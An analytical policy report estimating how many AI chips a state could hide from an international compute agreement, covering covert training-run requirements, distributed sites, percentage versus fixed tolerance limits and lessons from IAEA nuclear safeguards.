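Evidence on whistleblowers from other industries is encouraging but hard to apply to AI. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In the paper's sample, at least 87% of the whistleblowers acted for apparently moral reasons. The typical whistleblower was middle-aged, well educated and successful within a large organisation, as a senior engineer on a secret AI project might also be.

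However, the sample comes from public lists of notable cases and includes only people who came forward, so it can't show how many others knew of wrongdoing and stayed silent. Reporting a company in a country with legal protections is also much less risky than reporting a secret programme of one's own government. The moral motive could even discourage disclosure if staff believe the programme protects their country.

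Intelligence agencies don't need the host government's permission to look for missing chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself. Trade and financial records may also help. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, and C4ADS ran a two-year pilot that used public data to look for illicit nuclear trade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* explains that smugglers use front companies and forged documents and too often escape detection, but still leave traces in these records. Buyers of chips, servers and cooling equipment would presumably leave similar traces.

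### Many small sites instead of one large one

A violator could also divide the chips among many small sites and link them over the internet. Each site would be harder to identify from outside, but there would be more sites to find. Suppose the violator hides 100,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the end-of-2025 world stock, this way. The table shows how likely investigators would have to be to find each site to have a 50% chance of finding at least one, assuming each discovery is independent.

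| H100e per site | Number of sites | Chance per site needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 16 | 6,250 | 0.011%, or about 1 in 9,000 |

If a violator divides its chips among many small sites, investigators can have a much lower chance of finding each one and still have a reasonable chance of finding at least one. Dividing the chips helps the violator only if the chance of detection per site falls faster than the number of sites rises. This is probably true of satellite detection, which drops sharply below 10,000 H100e, and a site of 100 has no distinctive outward sign. It may not be true when investigators trace people and purchases, because every site needs equipment, electricity and someone to install and repair the machines.

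MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines training spread across sites small enough to escape registration under the group's draft agreement. Its author simulated such networks and concluded that the original rule left a gap because it counted only computing speed. MIRI has since added a memory limit, equal to the memory of 16 H100s, which it estimates nearly doubles a violator's costs and requires five times as many sites. A network able to train a frontier-scale model would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one.

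MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep an operation with 6,250 small sites secret. This is plausible given the number of sites and visitors, but MIRI doesn't estimate in its post how likely a technician would be to notice or report anything. A technician who visits one site may have no reason to suspect that it belongs to a network. Reports from the same maintenance team would also not be independent, so the 6,250 sites may offer far fewer than 6,250 separate chances of discovery.

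Finding one small site also helps inspectors less than finding a large one. At 16 H100e per site, each discovery would locate less than 0.02% of the 100,000, and the owner could claim that the machines were a legal private set. Inspectors would need evidence connecting the site to others, such as network traffic, a shared supplier or the technician's list of appointments. MIRI's draft lets the United States and China order inspections of suspect or random sites to look for such links, although it acknowledges that a violator can make the network traffic hard to interpret.

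Baker and colleagues are also more confident in whistleblowers and chip records than in satellites when the chips are widely dispersed. Chip records are equally useful whether the missing chips are in one building or thousands. If 100,000 of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 were missing, about 600 random checks against complete production records would reveal a gap with 95% probability.

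## How many hidden chips would a covert frontier training run need?

To repeat the largest training run with a published estimate, a violator would need about 163,000 hidden H100s for three months, or 40,000 for a year. Those are 0.8% and 0.2% of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. Developing such a model from scratch would take several times as much computing, because developers run many experiments before the final run. A violator who started from an existing model or had better algorithms could use far fewer chips.

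### The calculation

Rearranging the earlier formula for the size of a run gives the number of chips:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed in actual use. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from one another. At 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.78 million seconds), one H100 working on 16-bit numbers completes

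(0.989 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

| Size of run, FLOP | H100e needed for 90 days | Share of world stock, end of 2025 | H100e needed for one year | Share of world stock, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 325 | 0.002% | 80 | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 0.016% | 800 | 0.004% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 163,000 | 0.8% | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 1.6% | 80,000 | 0.4% |

The 325 chips in the first row would fit into 41 ordinary servers and draw about a third of a megawatt, so the building housing them would look like many others. The 163,000 chips would draw roughly 160 megawatts, more than a violator could easily hide at one site. Spread over a year, the same run would need about 40 megawatts, at one site or split among several.

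Other chips need converting. At the rates used earlier, 163,000 H100e equal about 65,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips or 250,000 of Huawei's.

### Precision and utilisation

Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, at twice the speed, could halve the number of chips needed. Developers had partly made this switch by early 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The gain may be smaller in practice, since some steps still need higher precision. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a peak speed only about 1.5 times as high for the one model in its sample that was trained in 8-bit. That would reduce the count from 163,000 chips to 106,000, or 0.5% of the world stock at the end of 2025.

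Lower precision wouldn't keep a violator under the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but it would let them reach the limit with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues count either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 10²⁴ operations in 8-bit still count as 10²⁴ FLOP.

Utilisation could easily be below 40%. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main training phase on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and slower links between chips. For reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in an appendix. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning because the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts, which uses them less efficiently than training does.

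| Assumptions for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | H100e needed | Share of world stock, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 65,000 | 0.3% |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 81,000 | 0.4% |
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 163,000 | 0.8% |
| 16-bit, 20% utilisation | 325,000 | 1.6% |
| 16-bit, 10% utilisation | 650,000 | 3.3% |

The first row uses the same assumptions as the 16-chip example at the beginning, which is why those chips seemed faster. A covert project would probably be closer to the lower rows if it relied on improvised sites, mixed hardware or a staff too small to fix problems quickly.

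xAI's training of Grok 4 provides a check on the formula. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. Over 90 days, that would occupy 114,000 H100s (0.6% of the end-of-2025 stock), 30% fewer than the formula gives for the same amount of computation. The estimates of chip-hours and total computation together imply that each chip averaged 57% of its 16-bit peak, which is unusually high. xAI may have done part of the training in 8-bit, or one of the estimates may be wrong, since both rest largely on vague statements from the company.

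### How large is a frontier run?

The compute needed for a frontier run rises as developers train larger models. Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when its developer published it. Leading models have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP since at least GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). By December 2025 a GPT-4-sized run was small. Lee calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete about 70 such runs in the time OpenAI took to train GPT-4.

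In September 2025, Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which it still names as the largest known run. There seems to be no reliable public estimate of the training compute for any frontier model released in 2026. Companies have disclosed a few chip counts, which allow only a rough calculation.

OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at its Texas site for GPT-6 Astra, its largest run so far (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive said they were Blackwells (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*). At 2.5 H100e each, 100,000 Blackwells equal 250,000 H100e, or 1.3% of the world stock at the end of 2025. Running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would have performed about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit or 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit. The total was therefore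 plausibly near 10²⁷ FLOP, but the length of the run is a guess.

xAI's next model could be larger. The company's parent, SpaceX, said in a stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026) that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2, the Memphis site with 1.1 million H100e (5.5% of the end-of-2025 stock). The whole site could complete about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. The actual run is probably much smaller, because Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use the site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

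These figures fall on either side of the long-run trend. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would take about 810,000 H100e running for 90 days, or 4% of the end-of-2025 stock.

Once an agreement had stopped that growth, a violator could build the most capable model by surpassing the best one that existed when the agreement began. If an agreement had begun in September 2025, that would have taken about 163,000 H100e for 90 days with the algorithms of the time. If one began after a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the number would be at least 325,000.

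### One run and a whole development programme

The final training run produces the finished model, but developers use most of their chips for other work. They test methods on smaller models, restart runs that fail, train models they never release, and use existing models to write synthetic training data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calling such experiments essential before an expensive run. A developer who skips them may spend months of computing on a flawed method.

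Denain and Wu compare the cost of final runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the two Chinese companies filed when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu converted the FLOP of each released model into dollars using the formula above and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
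|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

Denain and Wu warn that these shares of spending differ from shares of FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Spending is the better measure for counting chips, since a chip idling until an experiment restarts is still occupied.

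If the same multiples applied to a covert project with a final run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the whole project would need 4.4 to 10.4 times as much chip time as the final run alone. Finishing within a year would take 180,000 to 420,000 H100e, or 0.9% to 2.1% of the end-of-2025 stock. The project could instead use the same 163,000 H100e for every stage, in which case the experiments and final run would take 13 months to two and a half years, compared with 90 days for the final run alone.

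The multiples are rough. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs would be about 12%. The OpenAI figures come from investor documents that included projections for the end of 2024. They also cover several products, including a video generator, whereas a covert project would probably concentrate on one model and could drop some of this work.

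A follower may also need fewer experiments than a leader because it can copy methods that others have tested. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. They also cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models, which it could use to train its own models. A covert project could copy in similar ways until it caught up with the best existing model, but it would have to do its own experiments to go further.

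Extra chips don't fully make up for weaker research. Transformer notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, although xAI had used more data in its main training phase than anyone else. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had made. GPT-5 took less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, even though OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025.

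After training, the developer needs chips to run the model. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on this in 2024, compared with $5 billion on R&D. On these estimates, final training runs took only about 7% of the company's total compute spending, and other R&D took two thirds. In 2025 the company split its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and running models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

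A secret project would need far less computing power to run its models than a company serving a billion users. It could run the finished model on the chips that had trained it, but it would need more chips if it wanted many copies of one model to do research while the next was in training. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, predicts that a leading company working this way would use 5% to 10% of its computing power to run its AI researchers, 35% for their experiments, 20% for synthetic data and about 20% for training runs. No company has published such a breakdown.

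For comparison, OpenAI used an estimated 103,000 H100e in total at the end of 2023 (0.5% of the end-of-2025 world stock), 386,000 at the end of 2024 (1.9%) and 1.74 million at the end of 2025 (8.7%). The 2024 fleet was enough to develop several other models as well as GPT-4.5, whose final training run probably occupied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

The AI Futures Project's upper figure for what China could hide is 1.4% of the world's computing power, which was 280,000 H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about that much in late 2024 for research, training and serving all its customers. A state with that many hidden chips could support a serious development programme, but it would have less than half the computing power of SpaceXAI, which had 615,000 H100e (3.1%) and was the smallest of the five leading developers at the end of 2025.

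### Longer runs

A violator with fewer chips can run them for longer. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run that needs 40,000 H100e for a year would need 20,000, or 0.1% of the end-of-2025 stock, if it ran for two years.

Companies avoid very long runs because chips and algorithms keep improving. A company that starts later can use the improvements and may finish with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. Suppose a run must end on a fixed date and lasts *L* years. Each additional year means starting with methods and hardware that are about four times less efficient, so the run's useful computation is proportional to L ÷ (3 × 1.35)^L. This is largest when

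L = 1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

This matches Epoch AI's median estimate for the longest worthwhile run, which has an interval of 6 to 14 months.

A violator with a fixed set of hidden chips could usefully train for longer, since waiting would not bring better chips. With only algorithms improving, the best run length is about 11 months. If an agreement's restrictions on research slowed algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the best length would be two and a half years, and the same run would need only 16,000 H100e, or 0.08% of the end-of-2025 stock.

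A long run also gives investigators more time. At the 5% monthly chance of detection used earlier, they would have a 79% chance of finding the site within two and a half years. Some chips would fail during the run, and the violator could not openly buy replacements.

### Starting from an existing model

Anyone who has a trained model's weights (its parameters) can run the model or train it further without repeating the original training. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the released models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the formula, downloading either model saves a violator from needing 1,300 to 1,600 H100e for 90 days, less than 0.01% of the end-of-2025 stock.

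Stealing frontier weights would save far more chips. Anyone who obtained the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would avoid the final run, which needs 163,000 H100e, and most of the experiments behind it. A thief who only wanted to use the model would need no training chips.

Improving the stolen model would still take some computing. OpenAI built its first reasoning models by training existing ones further, and Epoch AI assumes that this took 1% to 30% of the computation used for the originals. For an original of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that is 5 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the extra training would need 1,600 to 49,000 H100e for 90 days. Much of it would be reinforcement learning, though, and if that lowered utilisation to 10%, the range would be 6,500 to 195,000 H100e, or 0.03% to 1% of the end-of-2025 stock. The upper figure exceeds the 163,000 H100e for the original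 run, so a small hidden stock might not be enough even with stolen weights.

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. About 33 H100e could exceed that limit in 90 days. That much training might add a specialised skill, but by Epoch AI's range it is far too little to turn a frontier model into a new reasoning model.

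### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that this requirement currently falls threefold a year, with an interval of twofold to sixfold. At threefold, matching a model that once took 163,000 H100e for 90 days would take 54,000 after one year, 18,000 after two and 6,000 after three, or 0.03% of the end-of-2025 stock. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to keep pace, which is one reason their draft also restricts AI research. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold. A ban on research would probably slow such progress, but a covert project could continue its own research and keep the results secret.

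Hidden chips also need not do the whole job if a violator can get declared chips to contribute some of the work.

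## Should the limit be a share of the world's chips or a fixed number?

An agreement needs a fixed number if its purpose is to stop anyone from secretly building a dangerous system, because a training run takes the same number of chips no matter how many exist elsewhere. A share makes sense if the purpose is to keep covert projects well behind monitored ones. The two limits soon diverge, because at recent growth rates the number of hidden chips allowed under a 1% limit more than doubles each year.

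### Turning a number into a share

A violator can use only the missing chips that it controls and can link together. The highest share that an agreement can tolerate is therefore

tolerable share = chips needed ÷ (world stock × fraction of missing chips that one violator can pool)

At 40% utilisation, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest with a published estimate, takes about 163,000 H100e for 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 3,250. The world stock at the end of 2025 was about 20.2 million H100e, so if one violator can pool every missing chip, the tolerable shares are

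163,000 ÷ 20.2 million ≈ 0.8%

3,250 ÷ 20.2 million ≈ 0.016%

If the violator can pool only some of them, more chips can safely go missing:

| Fraction one violator can pool | Missing H100e that allow a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of world stock, end of 2025 | Missing H100e that allow a run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Share of world stock, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 163,000 | 0.8% | 3,250 | 0.016% |
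| Half | 326,000 | 1.6% | 6,500 | 0.03% |
| A tenth | 1.63 million | 8.1% | 32,500 | 0.16% |

At each of these levels the violator has just enough chips, so a safe limit has to be lower. A violator who trained in 8-bit precision at 50% utilisation would need only 65,000 H100e for the larger run, or 0.3% of the stock. One who did half the work on declared chips without being noticed would need about 82,000 hidden chips (0.4%).

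The pooled fraction is hard to estimate because inspectors can't tell who holds the missing chips. If Beijing gathered a quarter of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China, it would have 165,000 (0.8% of the end-of-2025 stock), just enough for the larger run. A government that hid its own chips from the start could pool nearly all of them. A tolerance of 8% is therefore defensible only if the missing chips belong to private owners whom no government can compel. An agreement between states should assume full pooling.

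A uniform share would also treat countries differently. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If these proportions hold for the stock at the end of 2025, letting each country leave 1% of its own chips unaccounted for would allow the United States to hide about 145,000 H100e (0.7% of the world stock) and China about 20,000 (0.1%). A fixed limit of 163,000 H100e per country would instead require inspectors to account for about 99% of American chips but only 92% of Chinese ones. American negotiators might object to the closer scrutiny under a fixed limit, and Chinese negotiators to the larger American allowance under a uniform share.

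### What growth does to a percentage

Epoch AI has measured 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales since 2024, which means sales double about every nine months. In 2023 they grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which covered sales since 2022, was 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations.

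Both rates describe sales, but if sales keep growing steadily, the total stock soon grows at about the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, but it says elsewhere that companies sold roughly half of the 20 million H100e that year, which implies only a doubling. Either way, a percentage limit agreed at the start of 2025 would have allowed at least twice as many hidden chips by the end of the year.

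In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the world's stock of AI chips reaches about 200 million H100e by the start of 2029. That requires growth of about 2.15-fold a year from the end of 2025, which is slower than current trends suggest.

| Date and world stock | 1% of the stock, H100e | Tolerable share for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Tolerable share for 10²⁵ FLOP |
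|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, 20.2 million | 202,000 | 0.8% | 0.016% |
| End of September 2026, about 40 million (extrapolated) | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.008% |
| Start of 2029, 200 million (scenario) | 2 million | 0.08% | 0.0016% |
| Start of 2029, 300 million (if sales grow 2.5-fold a year) | 3 million | 0.05% | 0.001% |

The last two columns assume full pooling and a 90-day run. If the world had 200 million chips, a violator with 1% of them could carry out twelve runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter and a tenth of the world stock at the end of 2025. If 1% of that quarter's shipments had gone missing, the missing 20,000 H100e (0.1% of the same stock) would have been enough for six runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

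### An absolute standard

Under an absolute standard, the hidden chips must be too few to build a dangerous system. Setting this limit requires naming an amount of computation below which no system is dangerous, and the two run sizes used in earlier sections differ by a factor of 50. If the threshold is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a good inspectorate could probably keep the number of hidden chips below the limit of 163,000 H100e. If it is 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit falls to 3,250 H100e. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's most optimistic forecast, 10,000 hidden H100e (0.05% of the end-of-2025 stock), is about three times that limit.

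The number also depends on how quickly inspectors can find a hidden site, because a violator can make up for having fewer chips by running them for longer. If inspectors could reliably find any hidden site within 30 days, an agreement could leave up to 490,000 H100e unaccounted for (2.4% of the end-of-2025 stock) without making the larger run possible. If they needed a year, the limit would be 40,000 (0.2%).

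Better algorithms would make any fixed number out of date. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the limit has to fall just as fast. Meanwhile the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, so the tolerable share shrinks by a factor of 7.5 each year:

0.8% → 0.1% → 0.014%

An agreement could include a falling limit, but inspectors would then need to find a larger share of the chips every year. The alternative is to restrict research on algorithms, which is harder to monitor than chips. An absolute limit therefore works best in an agreement that also slows algorithmic progress and halts or closely controls chip production.

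### A relative standard

Under a relative standard, hidden chips are tolerable as long as any covert project stays well behind the monitored projects, on the assumption that governments with much stronger monitored systems could detect it or defend against whatever it built.

The *AI 2040* scenario relies on this reasoning. In the branch described earlier, the covert project has 0.25% of the world stock at the start of 2029, or about 500,000 H100e. About half of the world's chips are doing AI research and development, so the monitored projects have about 200 times as much computing power for this work. One of the plan's authors has argued that computing power is a key driver of progress, so a project with so little of it would advance very slowly. Under the absolute standard, the same 500,000 H100e would be too many, because they could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

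A share of the world stock is only a rough guide to how far behind a covert project is. Most chips serve customers, so the more useful comparison is with the leading monitored developer. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 (8.6% of the world stock). A covert project with 163,000 would have had 9% as much. If both devoted the same part of their chips to training, and the leader's runs had been growing fivefold a year, the covert project would be training models of the size that the leader had trained

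ln(1 ÷ 0.09) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.5 years earlier.

A lead of a year and a half is useful, but it depends on the covert project having no better algorithms than the leader had a year and a half earlier. If the project copied the leader's current methods, the gap in ability would be smaller. *AI 2040* gives this as one of the main reasons its plan relies on adding computing power instead of improving algorithms, which are easier to leak.

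Growth in the world's chip stock helps inspectors under this standard. A hidden stock of 202,000 H100e that receives no new chips falls from 1% of the world total to 0.1% when the total reaches 200 million. Its share of the world's capacity to run AI agents would fall faster than its share of H100e. Epoch AI finds that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

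The relative standard no longer works if the monitored projects stop advancing. If an agreement held them at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a covert project with 163,000 H100e would catch up in 90 days, whether the monitored stock was 20 million or 200 million H100e. One participant in an online discussion of *AI 2040* raised a more extreme case, in which governments dismantle the entire AI chip supply chain. A covert project with 100,000 H100e would have little strategic value in the original plan, where that is 0.05% of the stock, but it might have a great deal in a world with almost no other AI chips.

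A lead also doesn't protect against some kinds of harm. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could help someone make a biological weapon, better models elsewhere might not prevent an attack. And if the stronger monitored systems are dangerous, staying ahead of a covert project creates the risk that the agreement was meant to avoid. An agreement built on a relative standard would probably still need a fixed number for the systems it treats as too dangerous for anyone to build.

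### How nuclear inspectors use a fixed number

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses fixed amounts. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for material lost during manufacture, much as an estimate of chips needed has to allow for idle time. They are the same whether a country has one small reactor or tonnes of plutonium.

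Inspectors plan their work so that they can conclude that nobody has diverted 8 kg of plutonium, but states have no right to lose that much. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the original numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such. The group also proposed values for how quickly inspectors should detect a loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they might raise a false alarm. A chip agreement could likewise require inspectors to have, for example, a 95% chance of discovering a loss of 163,000 H100e within 90 days, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

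The time limit for nuclear material depends on how long a state would need to turn it into bomb components. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel. Chips already installed and linked together resemble the metal because a run on them could begin at once, though the run itself would still take time.

Inspectors compare what a plant should contain with what they measure. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF), and the US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the formula as

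MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the amount at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the amount at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 2,000 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 2,100 kg left. If inspectors measure 2,060 kg, the MUF is 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

That result need not mean that anyone stole plutonium. The plant handles it as powders and liquids, some of which stick to pipes, and every measurement has an error. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, an error of 1% is

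8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities

A state could hide the removal of enough plutonium for several bombs within that error. It could also remove the material slowly, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Taking 22 grams a day adds up to 8 kg in a year. To have a 95% chance of noticing a loss of 8 kg, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, inspectors would need a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plant's yearly throughput.

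Estimates of the world chip stock have the same weakness. An error of 5 to 10% in the total for the end of 2025 would be 1 million to 2 million H100e, enough for six to twelve runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days. As the stock grows, inspectors need greater precision to notice the loss of enough chips for one run. At the end of 2025, those chips were 0.8% of the stock, so their loss was easier to notice than the loss of 8 kg from a plant handling 8 tonnes (0.1%). In a stock of 200 million H100e, they would be 0.08%, and their loss would be slightly harder to notice than that of the 8 kg.

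### Chips are countable

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them. The Department of Energy distinguishes sites that process loose material from sites that hold separate items, such as sealed fuel rods. Some MUF is normal when a site processes loose material, but it should be zero at a site that holds separate items. Any other result there points to a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake.

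A data centre belongs to the second kind. Suppose one starts the year with 100,000 H100s, receives 20,000 and ships out 5,000. It should then have 115,000, so if inspectors count 114,900, 100 chips are missing (0.0005% of the world stock at the end of 2025). Inspectors can also use serial numbers to identify the missing chips and look up when each arrived and who signed for it, which they can't do for 100 grams of plutonium missing from a tank.

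An agreement therefore has little reason to allow for measurement error at declared sites, although it has to allow time to resolve lost paperwork and broken chips. Inspectors would still need to guard against deception. Two methods the IAEA lists, installing dummies and borrowing material from another site during an inspection, would work equally well with chips. Inspectors can detect borrowing by recording serial numbers at both sites, but a label is easy to copy. The secret key that a chip uses in location checks is much harder to fake.

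Chip factories are closer to plutonium plants, because their scrap rates vary and a manager can report good chips as rejects. The IAEA lists overstating the amount of discarded material as a concealment method. A small allowance for unexplained losses at factories may be unavoidable unless inspectors watch the rejects being destroyed.

### Was everything on the list?

Counting can show that a declaration is correct (the listed chips are where the state says they are) but not that it is complete (the state has listed all its chips). The IAEA makes the same distinction, and in 1993 it began a programme to strengthen its checks on completeness after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states it was already inspecting.

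Baker (2023) reviews the history of nuclear inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The older inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system. Baker finds no known major failures under the strongest version, but that version has faced only a few known attempts at serious violations, so its record is hard to judge.

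South Africa is the closest nuclear parallel to an initial declaration of chips. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October, it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material without mentioning the weapons, which President F. W. de Klerk disclosed only in March 1993. Inspectors had to decide whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had spent years producing in secret.

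Weighing the declared uranium could not settle the question, so inspectors also used the enrichment plant's past operating records to estimate how much it could have produced. The estimate was consistent with the declaration. But such estimates have their own error. If a plant had produced 1,000 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, inspectors would need to know its past output to within 2.5% to rule out a hidden significant quantity.

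Inspectors could check a declaration of chips in the same way, using records of silicon wafers, memory deliveries and sales to estimate how many chips each state should have. For the stock at the end of 2025, their estimate would need to be accurate to within 0.8% to rule out enough hidden chips for a 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They would start with better evidence than inspectors had in South Africa, because most of the chips are only a few years old and foreign companies hold many of the records, though not those for Huawei's chips.

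South Africa had also given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it, so it gave inspectors unusually wide access. Even so, the inspectors did not report their findings on the full programme until autumn 1993, about two years after the declaration. In that time, a state with 20,000 hidden H100e (0.1% of the end-of-2025 stock) could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

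## What tolerance do existing proposals imply, and is it low enough?

No published proposal specifies how many AI chips may go missing, but four of them limit training runs, and each limit implies a number. Under the strictest limit, a violator could break the rules within 90 days using about 325 hidden H100e, or 0.002% of the world stock at the end of 2025. Under the loosest, it would need about 325,000 (1.6%). The most optimistic forecast of what inspectors would miss is 10,000 H100e (0.05%), so counting chips alone almost certainly can't enforce the strictest limits. Supporters of those limits answer that other rules, mainly restrictions on research, would make the missing chips much less useful.

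### The limits, converted into chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set thresholds: MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, and three proposals from 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The limits below for the three 2025 proposals come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Brackets show shares of the world stock at the end of 2025.

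| Proposal | Ban on training above | H100e that reach the ban in 90 days | Clusters that need monitoring or a licence | Ban on clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 (0.002%) | Over 16 H100e (0.00008%) | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 (0.016%) | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 (1.6%) | Over 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100 H100e (0.0005%) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100e (0.05%) |
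| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 (1.6%) | Over 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100e (0.005%) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100e (0.5%) |

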